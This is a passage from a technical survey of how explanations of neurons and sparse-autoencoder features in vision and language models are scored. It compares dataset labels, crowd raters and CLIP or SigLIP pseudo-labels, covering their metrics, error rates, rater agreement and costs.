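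When "dog" is one of the available labels, it correctly scores highest on both metrics. If it is missing, "animal" scores highest on correlation and "Labrador retriever" scores highest on inverse AUC. "Labrador retriever" gets a high inverse AUC of 0.94 even though it leaves out more than 99% of the images that activate the neuron.

Attribute labels describe parts and properties instead of the whole object. The best-known set is CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill or the pattern on the breast. Annotators labelled each photograph separately and recorded how confident they were. Researchers can use these labels to test an explanation such as "striped breast", which they couldn't do with species names alone.

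For text, labels can apply to single tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues list a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues that used F1 to score linear probes (directions trained to detect a property) against token labels. To label tokens, the evaluator has to decide exactly which ones belong to a concept. Suppose a neuron detects place names but activates only on the last token of each name. If every name has two tokens and both have the label, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If the labels apply to whole sentences, the same neuron gets a perfect score. Neither labelling is wrong, but token labels also test whether the explanation gives the position of the activation.

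### Concepts without a label

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. *Beyond Top Activations* later measured how well explanations from several methods fit neurons in two ImageNet classifiers by correlating the neurons' activations with SigLIP's pseudo-labels. Network Dissection's explanations had an average correlation of 0.124 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.034 on a vision transformer. INVERT's explanations averaged 0.187 and 0.134, and the best method's averaged 0.241 and 0.297.

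The researchers think this is probably because Broden lacks the higher-level concepts, such as animal species, that late neurons in an ImageNet network respond to. Results for combined explanations support this. Another method joins several Broden concepts with "and", "or" and "not", which should help if Broden has the right concepts but a single one isn't enough to describe a neuron, yet it scored only 0.140 and 0.047. Combining concepts raised INVERT's score on ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.234 but lowered its score on the transformer.

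Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, because the dataset and metric also changed. Network Dissection chose its labels by IoU on Broden's images, but the evaluation scored them by correlation on ImageNet's images. The transformer's result has a further problem because Network Dissection needs a map of activations, and each of these neurons has only one number per image. The researchers filled a whole map with that number and note that the method was not meant to work this way.

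They also expect Broden to do better on earlier layers, or on networks trained on the scene dataset Places365. The crowd check by Bau and colleagues partly supports this. Network Dissection did well on a network trained on places, but it did best at the highest layer and worst at the lowest. Broden seems to suit objects and parts in scenes better than animal species or the simplest visual patterns.

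When a dataset has no label for the concept a neuron detects, another label can still score well enough that the evaluator doesn't notice the gap. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 photographs of dogs, 100 from each of 100 breeds, with breed as the only label. One neuron activates on wet fur, which appears in 200 photographs. Labradors often swim, so 40 of the 200 show Labradors. No breed matches the neuron better than "Labrador", which has a recall of 0.2, a precision of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.27 with the neuron. Its IoU is 0.15, well above the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for pixels. These scores are respectable by the standards of real neurons.

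Adding breeds can make the mistake look more convincing. If 30 of the wet dogs are Newfoundlands, "Labrador or Newfoundland" has a correlation of 0.34. The score rises because the explanation now includes more dogs that swim, although the explanation still does not mention water. The dataset contains 60 dry Labradors that do not activate the neuron and 160 wet dogs of other breeds that do, which is enough to expose the error. A person who looked at these photographs would probably notice the wet fur. But the dataset has no label for wet fur, so the evaluator cannot score the correct explanation without new labels.

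### The same neurons on different images

Even a labelled concept can score differently on a different set of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on the same scene classifier separately with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). 123 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off on both, and about half got very different labels. The count is 60 in the paper's main text and 69 in its appendix.

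| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

The first two rows are close enough to be the same finding in different words, but the others are not. A neuron might respond to both horses and pool tables, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both of their labels. The neuron might instead respond to something the two have in common, such as legs under a wide body, though they did not test this. The best available label would then be "pool table" in a dataset full of rooms and "horse" in one full of animals.

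The two datasets contain very different images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained directions in activation space to detect 32 concepts, once on each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of about 0.9. But even though the labels on each dataset were accurate, the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

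Text models show a similar effect. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences, against 14% of lists of random sentences, so the annotators were not simply imagining patterns.

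Part of the cause is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language. BERT's representations differ so much between the four datasets that a linear classifier can usually identify which one a sentence came from. A label such as "questions about songs" could fit the neuron well on Quora and badly elsewhere, even if every label were correct.

As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing on several datasets, which shows how far an explanation generalises, while Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a dataset similar to the network's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested similarity by retraining the classifier's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original predictions. This succeeded for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice here but still far from a full match. Evaluators often have little choice, because few large datasets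 have concept labels.

### Matching SAE features to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues used annotated data to judge whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by looking for the features that best matched each annotated concept. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were CUB's 312 attributes and the 80 object categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

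The simplest method matches each concept to the single feature with the highest F1 score. This penalises an SAE that has split a concept across several features. Suppose 100 images show horses. One feature activates on 60 of them and on 5 images without horses. Another activates on 35 of the remaining horse images and on 5 different images without horses. Their F1 scores are 0.73 and 0.50, but an image that activates either feature very probably shows a horse, and the two features combined have an F1 of 0.93.

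Klotz and colleagues find such groups with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. The method first picks the feature that best fits the full list of images with the concept. It then removes the images this feature has accounted for and picks the feature that best fits the rest. An image counts as a match if any chosen feature activates on it. The search ends when another feature would no longer raise F1, or after three features in the main experiments. Their recommended version selects features by $F_{0.5}$, a variant of F1 that favours recall in the sense used here. Missing many horses matters less because later features may find them, whereas a feature's activations on other images stay in the result.

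Groups of features scored higher than single features for every type of SAE on both datasets. More features give more chances of a lucky match, so each score is the difference from an untrained SAE of the same size with the same matching method. Searching for features that complement each other also raised scores. With groups of up to ten, an SAE with 256 features scored 0.34 on COCO using this search, compared with 0.08 using the ten features with the best individual scores. For an SAE with 2,048 features, the scores were 0.40 and 0.16.

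The method works for a concept divided into subtypes, such as horses with and without riders, but not for every kind of splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", split into a feature for stripes and one for the belly. Accepting an image when either feature activates would include birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies, so the method would have to require both features at once.

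Co-occurrence can still produce a good match. In one of the paper's examples, the four top images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to create image pairs that test for this. In synCUB (2,933 pairs), the model replaced one attribute of a bird with another, such as a plain breast with a spotted one. In synCOCO (2,534 pairs), it removed an object from a scene.

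Let $m_a(x)$ be 1 if any feature matched to attribute $a$ activates on image $x$, and 0 otherwise. For an edit from $x$ to $\hat{x}$ that adds attribute $a$ and removes attribute $b$, the score is the average over all pairs of

$$\big(m_a(\hat{x})-m_a(x)\big)-\big(m_b(\hat{x})-m_b(x)\big)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when the features for "spotted" always switch on and those for "plain" always switch off. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. Three existing measures of SAE quality did not reliably separate them from trained SAEs, and one gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

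Scoring the SAEs on edited images, rather than by their match with the labels, changed which ones came out best. For TopK SAEs, a common type, the match with CUB's labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the match improved up to 512 or 1,024 features and then levelled off, while the score on edited images fell at larger sizes for three of the four types. Across all SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on CUB. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. A higher match with the annotations therefore did not guarantee that the features responded to the labelled objects.

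The edited images have errors too. In a blind check of 150 synCUB pairs that had passed an automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%. synCOCO contains only pairs that passed a human check, in which reviewers rejected 36% of the pairs the filter had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. The group matched to an attribute that the edit did not touch switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for a test meant to isolate a single change.

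### Errors in the annotations

Some mismatches between features and labels come from labelling errors rather than faults in the features. For "striped breast" in CUB, Klotz and colleagues found that all four top images fitted the description at least partly, but one clearly had the wrong label. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed orange birds without the label, but the annotators were right because the orange was on the birds' undersides. The features had responded to the colour but not its position. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell the labelling error from the feature error.

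Other results suggest that CUB's attributes are hard to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network and measured their average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 2.3% for CUB's attributes, whereas a model trained on CUB reached 65.9% for the bird species. Klotz and colleagues trained a full network on the attributes and got an average F1 of only 0.42. Noisy labels would explain these figures, but so would small details that are hard to see, so the figures are not estimates of how many labels are wrong.

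Wrong class labels distort scores less than the random errors of crowd workers. Each ImageNet photograph has one of 1,000 labels, so a mistake removes one label from the right class and adds one to a wrong class. If 5% of images have the wrong class and the mistakes are spread evenly, a class of 50 images loses two or three correct labels and gains two or three wrong ones, and the correlation of a perfect explanation falls only to about 0.95. It falls to 0.04 when the labels come from a crowd worker who answers 23% of yes-or-no questions wrongly.

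Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If annotators often confuse two similar species, most of the errors fall on those two classes. A classifier trained on labels from the same annotators may also learn the confusion. Its neurons' activations would then match the wrong labels, and their explanations would score too high. Dataset labels are sometimes also used to check other sources. *Beyond Top Activations* tested its crowd workers against ImageNet labels, so any error in ImageNet could count against a worker who was right.

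Having only one label per image probably causes more trouble than wrong labels do. A photograph of a Labrador with a tennis ball is labelled "Labrador", so the ball counts as absent. If 50 images are labelled "tennis ball" and another 50 show a ball under some other label, half of the correct labels are missing, as in the missing labels test. The F1 score of a neuron that detects tennis balls perfectly then falls by a third, while its inverse AUC hardly changes.

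Pixel labels for every object would solve this problem, and segmentation models, which outline objects automatically, can now supply them instead of annotators. If the existing labels don't cover a concept, such as wet fur, an evaluator can also ask people to look at the images again.

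## Labels from human raters

Human raters can label images for any concept that can be put into words, such as wet fur, even if no existing dataset covers it. The data they produce depends on the task. Researchers have asked raters whether a text fits a group of images, what a group of images has in common, which of two new images belongs with a group, and whether a single image contains a concept. Only the last task gives a concept vector that works with every metric.

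### Rating a text against the top images

In the most common task, raters see the images that activate a neuron most and decide whether an explanation fits them. Bau and colleagues showed 15 images and asked for a yes or no. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) showed the top 10 and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) also used a five-point scale, on which raters indicated how much they agreed that a description "accurately describes most of the above 10 images".

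Oikarinen and colleagues prove that counting the top images that fit an explanation measures recall and nothing else. Let $T$ be the set of images on the rater's screen. These are the strongly activating images, so $B(a_k)$ is 1 on $T$ and 0 elsewhere, and the formula for recall becomes

$$s_{\text{recall}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}[B(c_t)]_i$$

The score leaves out the labels of all other images. A single rating for the whole group contains even less information, because the evaluator can't tell which of the ten images fit the text. Agreeing that a text describes "most" of them roughly means that recall is above one half, and raters may disagree on whether six fitting images out of ten deserve a 3 or a 4.

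Suppose 6,000 of 50,000 images show a dog, and a neuron activates on only 50 of them, all greyhounds. The top 10 images all show dogs, so raters will accept "dog", although that label's precision is below 0.01. They would probably accept "greyhound" and "animal" too.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) reports a similar result for a network that generates pictures of living rooms. Workers named what they saw in the top images of each unit in one or two words, and 201 units got a human label. For 154 of these, a segmentation model also supplied a confident label, which was the same word in 104 cases. When a second group of workers rated the labels, a majority accepted each human label and 149 of the 154 automatic ones. At least 45 units therefore had two different labels that most raters accepted. Most of the mismatched labels differed only slightly in how specific they were, and recall is poor at detecting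 that kind of difference.

The result also depends on how the evaluator picks the top images. Ranking images by the mean of a channel's activation grid can give a different top 10 from ranking them by its maximum. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* uses the mean and notes that the maximum would probably have been better for MILAN, one of the methods it compares.

Zhou and colleagues had workers name the theme of each unit's top 60 images and then mark which images fit it, so they obtained a concept label for each image. But the same worker did both, and someone who picks a broad name such as "furniture" will find few images that don't fit it.

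### Describing what the images share

Raters can also write explanations. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks to train MILAN, a system that writes explanations automatically. For each unit, three workers saw the 15 images that most activated it, with the most active regions highlighted, and summarised what the regions showed in one sentence. To qualify, workers had to choose the best caption for two other neurons. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so the 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,800 before fees.

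A rater's description of a neuron is another explanation to test, and somebody still has to label the images to test it. The description is also based only on the images that activate the neuron most. One neuron in the paper activates on grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Someone who sees only its top images may write "grass near animals", but can't tell from them whether the neuron also activates on grass alone.

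People also describe the same images differently. For one unit, the three descriptions were "long, thin objects", "chains, poles and animals" and "brown snakes". A lamp post is a long, thin object and arguably a pole, but it isn't a snake, so the three descriptions lead to three different concept vectors. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's representations of their words. Average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

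MILAN's descriptions of four networks agreed with the human ones slightly better than the human ones agreed with each other, at 0.31 to 0.38. This is weak evidence that MILAN described the neurons better than people did. A model trained on many people's descriptions may learn their most typical wording, which could match any one person's sentence better than another person's would. When *Beyond Top Activations* compared eight explanation methods using SigLIP's pseudo-labels, MILAN came last on both networks, with average correlations of 0.092 on ResNet-50 and 0.019 on the vision transformer. The transformer result is less informative because MILAN, like Network Dissection, needs an activation map, which those neurons don't have. Training on descriptions of top images may still be part of the reason for the low scores, since correlation also counts the images on which a neuron activates weakly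 or not at all.

### Choosing between two new images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used images rather than text to explain each unit in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range. They then saw two new images, one from each end, and chose the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. The study covered 767 units in nine networks, and about 30 participants saw each unit.

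A unit's score is the share of correct choices, and guessing would give 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues class this score as a variant of AUC. The participant's own idea of the unit replaces the concept label. A participant who sees no difference guesses, which on average earns the same half credit as a tie in AUC. The method produces only comparisons between pairs of images, not a concept vector.

Leaving out the written explanation avoids the problem of bad wording, and participants don't need to know the word "spoonbill" to see that two birds look alike. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives a related reason for leaving it out: when an SAE feature gets a low score, the feature, its explanation or the scoring may be at fault. But without a written explanation, an evaluator can't find out whether "dogs" is a good one.

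With the most extreme images, participants were right about 80% of the time in all nine networks, and the newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two networks, using less extreme new images and the same reference examples. Scores fell sharply even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation. An image at that point still activates the unit strongly by most standards, though in a dataset of about a million images, about 10,000 activate it more. The harder test would be unfair if units did something different at lower activations, so the researchers looked at 15 GoogLeNet units. They found a single smooth distribution of activations, with no separate peak at the top. So people can apparently recognise what a unit's very top images have in common without being able to predict much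 else about the unit. That is a reason to distrust any score based on top images alone, with or without a text explanation.

### The error rate for single images

When raters judge images one at a time, the evaluator can include images that barely activate the neuron. With three raters, each entry in the concept vector is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For the greyhound neuron, raters would also mark other breeds as dogs, so "dog" would correctly get a low score.

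*Beyond Top Activations* tested the accuracy of such labels by having nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 600 images for each of 10 neurons in ResNet-50. About 23% of the answers were wrong when checked against ImageNet's labels. The study's earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported an error rate of 13%, based on fewer neurons.

The gap between 13% and 23% suggests that no single human error rate applies everywhere. In an average over ten concepts, one concept with half its answers wrong adds five percentage points. The error rate also depends on how many of the images are easy to judge. An evaluator who uses 23% for a different set of explanations assumes that they are as hard to judge as those ten concepts.

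ImageNet's labels are not fully reliable either. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, cite estimates that about 20% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong and that 15–21% of its images show objects from several classes. *Beyond Top Activations* uses classes chosen because they seemed less ambiguous, so these problems probably affect its test less, but they may still account for part of the 23%.

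### Agreement between raters

Agreement between raters can be measured without any reference labels. The usual statistic for more than two raters is Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let $\bar P$ be the share of rater pairs who give the same answer about an image, averaged over all images, and let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers. Two raters who answered at random with that frequency would agree with probability $P_e$:

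$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If pairs of raters agree 90% of the time and half of all answers are "yes", then $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If only 10% of the answers are "yes", $P_e$ rises to 0.82 and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Low kappa values are therefore partly a result of rare concepts.

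*Beyond Top Activations* measured kappa in its test against ImageNet and in its main study, where workers judged explanations that five automated methods produced for 200 neurons.

| Raters | Neurons | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| three of the paper's authors | the 10 test neurons | 0.774 |
| crowd workers | the 10 test neurons | 0.395 |
| crowd workers | main study, ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| crowd workers | main study, vision transformer | 0.191 |

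The value of 0.395 is higher than a simple error model allows. Suppose every answer has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of all others, and a share $p$ of the images contains the concept. Then

$$\kappa=(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

which is the square of the factor by which the same errors shrink a correlation. It is largest when half the images contain the concept, where it equals $(1-2e)^2$. For $e=0.23$ that is only 0.29. Since the workers agreed more than this, their mistakes can't have been evenly spread. They must have fallen more heavily on some concepts, on some images or on one kind of answer, such as overlooking a concept that is there. Some of the extra agreement may also come from images on which the workers were right and ImageNet was wrong.

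By the same formula, the authors' kappa of 0.774 corresponds to an error rate of 6% or less, if their mistakes were independent and evenly spread. But they designed the study together and may have shared an understanding of borderline cases that other careful people wouldn't have, so their high agreement doesn't prove that their answers are correct.

### Why raters disagree

Some workers don't pay attention. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, and still discarded 57,310 of 133,310 responses. They rejected workers who got more than one of five obvious trials wrong, finished 45 trials in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. About 10,600 of the discarded responses were excluded only because the worker had taken part twice. The rest, 35% of all responses, had some other problem.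 Zhou and colleagues used a simpler check, hiding three clearly out-of-place images among each unit's top 60. Workers couldn't submit their answers until they had marked all three.

*Beyond Top Activations* required workers to have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. In the researchers' own tests, a task with 15 images took about 15 seconds. At one second per image, even a willing worker may miss a small object in the background. Workers click only on the images that contain the concept, and an image they skip counts as a "no", so haste mostly produces false negatives.

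Workers also make mistakes because they lack knowledge. One neuron in the vision transformer seems to activate only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. A worker who can't tell an ibex from other horned animals will make mistakes however slowly they work, and test images with obvious answers won't reveal this.

Other disagreements arise because the concept has no clear boundary. Two careful people may differ on whether a fox, a toy dog or a paw at the edge of the picture counts as a dog. Written rules can settle such cases, but the evaluator then tests the rules as well as the explanation. Raters seem particularly likely to disagree in this way about colours, textures and shapes. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, people found texture detectors in lower layers harder to label than object detectors in the highest layer.

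Sometimes the explanation itself is at fault. In the main study, MAIA, an explanation method based on a large language model, sometimes produced the text "Undetermined Selectivity", and no rater can say which photographs contain that. Better raters wouldn't help, and such an explanation deserves a low score because nobody can apply it to an image.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Suppose five of nine raters see the concept in an image. A majority vote gives a label of 1, on the assumption that the image either contains the concept or doesn't and that the other four raters are wrong. An average gives 0.56, which fits the definition of the concept vector as a probability.

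The main evidence for treating disagreement as noise is that the authors agreed with each other more than the workers did. On the same ten concepts, kappa was 0.774 among the authors and 0.395 among the workers. If the concepts had been vague, the authors should have disagreed a good deal as well, so most of the workers' disagreement on these concepts probably came from the workers themselves.

But the researchers had picked the ten concepts for their clarity. MAIA's explanation of a ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", is less clear. A dull green lawn is a borderline case, and the neuron may activate on it only weakly, in which case a label of 0.56 would match the activation better than a 0 or a 1. Kappa was also lower in the main study, where workers judged real explanations instead of hand-picked classes. Vague explanations may have caused the extra disagreement, but rarer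 concepts would lower kappa too.

Averages also have a weakness, since careless raters can produce a 5–4 split too. If each of nine raters independently errs 23% of the time, about 12% of all images will split them 5–4 in either direction, including images with an obvious right answer. An evaluator could show the split images to a few careful raters. If they agree, the split was noise, and if they also disagree, the concept is vague. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests a rating format that lets raters mark an answer as indeterminate, which would separate "I can't tell" from a mistake.

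Even genuine vagueness counts against an explanation to some extent. An explanation should let people predict when a neuron activates, and they can't do that reliably if each of them applies it differently. Averaged labels are better for measuring how well a vague concept fits a neuron, but an evaluator should also report how much the raters disagreed, because the score alone doesn't show it.

### The cost of labelling every image

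In *Beyond Top Activations*, a task with 15 images cost $0.06, of which the worker received $0.05. At that rate, evaluating one explanation of one neuron on 50,000 images costs about $200 with one rating per image, or about $600 with three. The researchers estimate that evaluating a few thousand neurons this way could cost about $1 million.

The other tasks are far cheaper.

| Task | Typical design | Cost |
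|---|---|---|
| rate a text against the top images | *CLIP-Dissect*, three raters | $0.15 per explanation, before fees |
| describe the top images | MILAN, three descriptions | $0.24 per unit, before fees |
| choose between two new images | Zimmermann and colleagues, about 30 answers | about $3.60 per unit |
| label every image | *Beyond Top Activations*, three raters | $600 per explanation |

*CLIP-Dissect* evaluated up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks. At three raters per neuron, payments to workers for the whole study come to at most $300, half the cost of labelling 50,000 images for a single explanation.

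Crowd studies of top-activating images date back to 2014. Many studies used no other images, probably because top images are cheap to rate and include many positive examples if the explanation is good. However, this leaves out the images that could show an explanation to be too broad. A small random sample would also be cheap to rate, but it usually contains no examples of a rare concept. *Beyond Top Activations* later reduced the cost of rating a wider range of images to about $2 per explanation by choosing informative images and combining the ratings statistically.

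### Experts and AI assistance

Some explanations need raters with specialist knowledge, as *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges. In an early example, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) had experts identify what units in mammogram classifiers respond to, using Network Dissection's displays of highly activating regions. Like other description tasks, this one is restricted to top images. Expert labels for a full dataset would be hard to get. Even at the crowd workers' speed of one image per second, one person would need about 14 hours to label 50,000 images for a single explanation, and labelling a mammogram takes much longer than a second.

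Crowd workers can now let an AI model answer for them. The checks that Zimmermann and colleagues used would probably not catch this, because a capable image model would pass the obvious trials and a worker could answer at a plausible pace. These labels might be more accurate than a hurried person's. But workers who use the same model will repeat its mistakes, so kappa would rise even where the labels are wrong, and adding raters would no longer reduce the error.

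Researchers may also deliberately show annotators AI predictions. In a case study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators who saw a multimodal model's predictions confirmed them or incorporated them into their own answers in about half of the difficult cases. Predictions can help annotators recognise an unfamiliar species, but in difficult cases annotators may also accept a wrong prediction because it sounds plausible. The final labels are then not independent of the model, which matters most if a similar model wrote the explanations. An evaluator who wants human labels as an independent check has to collect them before the raters see any predictions.

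## Pseudo-labels from image-text models

An image-text model such as CLIP or SigLIP can label 50,000 images for thousands of explanations at a small fraction of the cost of crowd workers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a SigLIP model took about 30 minutes to process their images on one graphics card, and that they did not have to repeat this step for new neurons or networks. Evaluators can also use any phrase as a concept, including ones that no dataset has labels for. But the labels are predictions, and for some kinds of concept they are little better than guesses.

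### From a similarity to a probability

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both lists have the same length. The similarity between a text $t$ and an image $x$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s(t,x)=\frac{E_T(t)\cdot E_I(x)}{\lVert E_T(t)\rVert\,\lVert E_I(x)\rVert}$$

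OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of images with captions. Training raised each image's similarity to its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. For a list of texts $t_1,\dots,t_M$, the comparison takes the form of a softmax, in which $a$ controls how strongly the best text stands out:

$$p(t_m\mid x)=\frac{e^{a\,s(t_m,x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{a\,s(t_j,x)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves $p$ unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. CLIP therefore learns which caption fits an image best, but its training does not set a similarity threshold above which a concept counts as present.

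*CLIP-Dissect* reports an experiment in naming the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier using only images from CIFAR-100, a dataset without dogs or birds. CLIP's similarities still led to the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs were enough to identify two kinds of heron. The similarities are useful for finding a name, but a correct concept vector for "heron" would be 0 on all of those images.

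The softmax does not solve the problem, because its output for each text depends on the other texts in the list. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass, and the scaled similarities are 5 for "dog", 5 for "grass" and 0 for "car". The softmax gives "dog" and "grass" 0.50 each, although both are present. Adding "puppy" to the list, also with a similarity of 5, lowers "dog" to 0.33.

SigLIP, from 2023, is a similar model whose developers trained it to judge each image-text pair separately. Oikarinen and Weng chose it for this reason, since most images contain several concepts. They turn its similarities into labels with a sigmoid function:

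$$[c_t]_i=\sigma\big(a\,(s(t,x_i)+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The label is 0.5 when the similarity equals $-b$, and $a$ determines how quickly the label changes around that point. With $a=50$ and $b=-0.1$, for example, similarities of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 become labels of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Oikarinen and Weng chose $a$ and $b$ to make the labels match ImageNet's classes and broader classes from WordNet as closely as possible.

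Every concept uses the same pair of values, so if similarities tend to be lower for textures than for animals, textures will get labels that are too low on every image. ImageNet's missing labels also lower the fitted probabilities.

### What rounding loses

Labels that are too low distort correlation less than they distort metrics that need yes-or-no labels. Suppose two of ten images show dogs and get labels of 0.45 and 0.40, while the other eight get 0.02. These labels have a correlation of 0.998 with a neuron that activates only on the two dog images, and equally on both. Rounding at 0.5 turns all ten labels into 0, so F1 is 0.

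A test in which Oikarinen and colleagues paired output neurons with right and wrong explanations shows how much rounding the labels hurts in practice. A perfect score is 1. F1 uses rounded labels, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve takes every label threshold into account. Both metrics binarize the activations.

| Concepts | Dataset labels, F1 | Dataset labels, curve | SigLIP labels, F1 | SigLIP labels, curve |
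|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet classes and broader classes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Dataset labels are already 0 or 1, and with them the two metrics do equally well. With SigLIP's labels, F1 is 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the other metric, which is roughly the loss from rounding. The rest of the loss comes from the labels themselves, and it is largest when the test includes broader classes. Some of these have names that rarely appear in captions. Oikarinen and Weng's example is "leporid", the WordNet class that contains rabbits.

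### Choosing and scoring explanations

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to measure the similarity between every image and every entry in a list of concepts, usually 20,000 common English words. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this gives a billion similarities from only 70,000 runs of the encoders. CLIP-Dissect then records the neuron's activation on each image and chooses the word whose similarities best match the activations as the explanation.

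The way of matching makes a large difference. When the researchers compared the two lists by their cosine, they named only 16% of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier correctly, choosing from the 1,000 class names. Their preferred formula named 95% correctly:

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{x}\log\big(1+q(x)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big)-\log p(t)$$

Here $q(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. It is 0 for all other images, so they add nothing to the score. A word that does not fit an image at all loses about 6.2 points for the top image and 3.5 for the hundredth, so one odd image cannot rule it out. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of many other neurons.

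Oikarinen and Weng wanted explanations to cover weaker activations too. They estimate that the 15 images that most activate a ResNet-50 neuron account for only 0.26% of its total effect on the network's accuracy and loss. Their method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and predicts its activation from their labels:

$$\hat a(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{P}(t_j\mid x)$$

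One neuron's explanation is 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument" + 0.47. If an image's labels for these concepts are 0.9 and 0.05, the predicted activation is 2.74. The method learns the weights from 70% of the images. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each raises the correlation on another 10% of the images by more than 0.02. The labels for this step can come from a dataset or from SigLIP.

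Oikarinen and Weng score the result using simulation, a method they adapted from OpenAI's work on language models. A second, larger SigLIP model labels the remaining 20% of the images (10,000 for ImageNet), and the score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these labels and the real ones. An explanation with a single concept needs no weights, because its predicted activation is its concept vector. *LINE* (2026) introduces an explanation method based on a language model but scores explanations with the same SigLIP model.

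### Labels for parts of an image

SigLIP gives only one label for the whole image. The average score of Linear Explanations falls from 0.38 in the last block of ResNet-50 to 0.23 in the first. Oikarinen and Weng think one reason is that their labels don't include location, which matters more in early layers.

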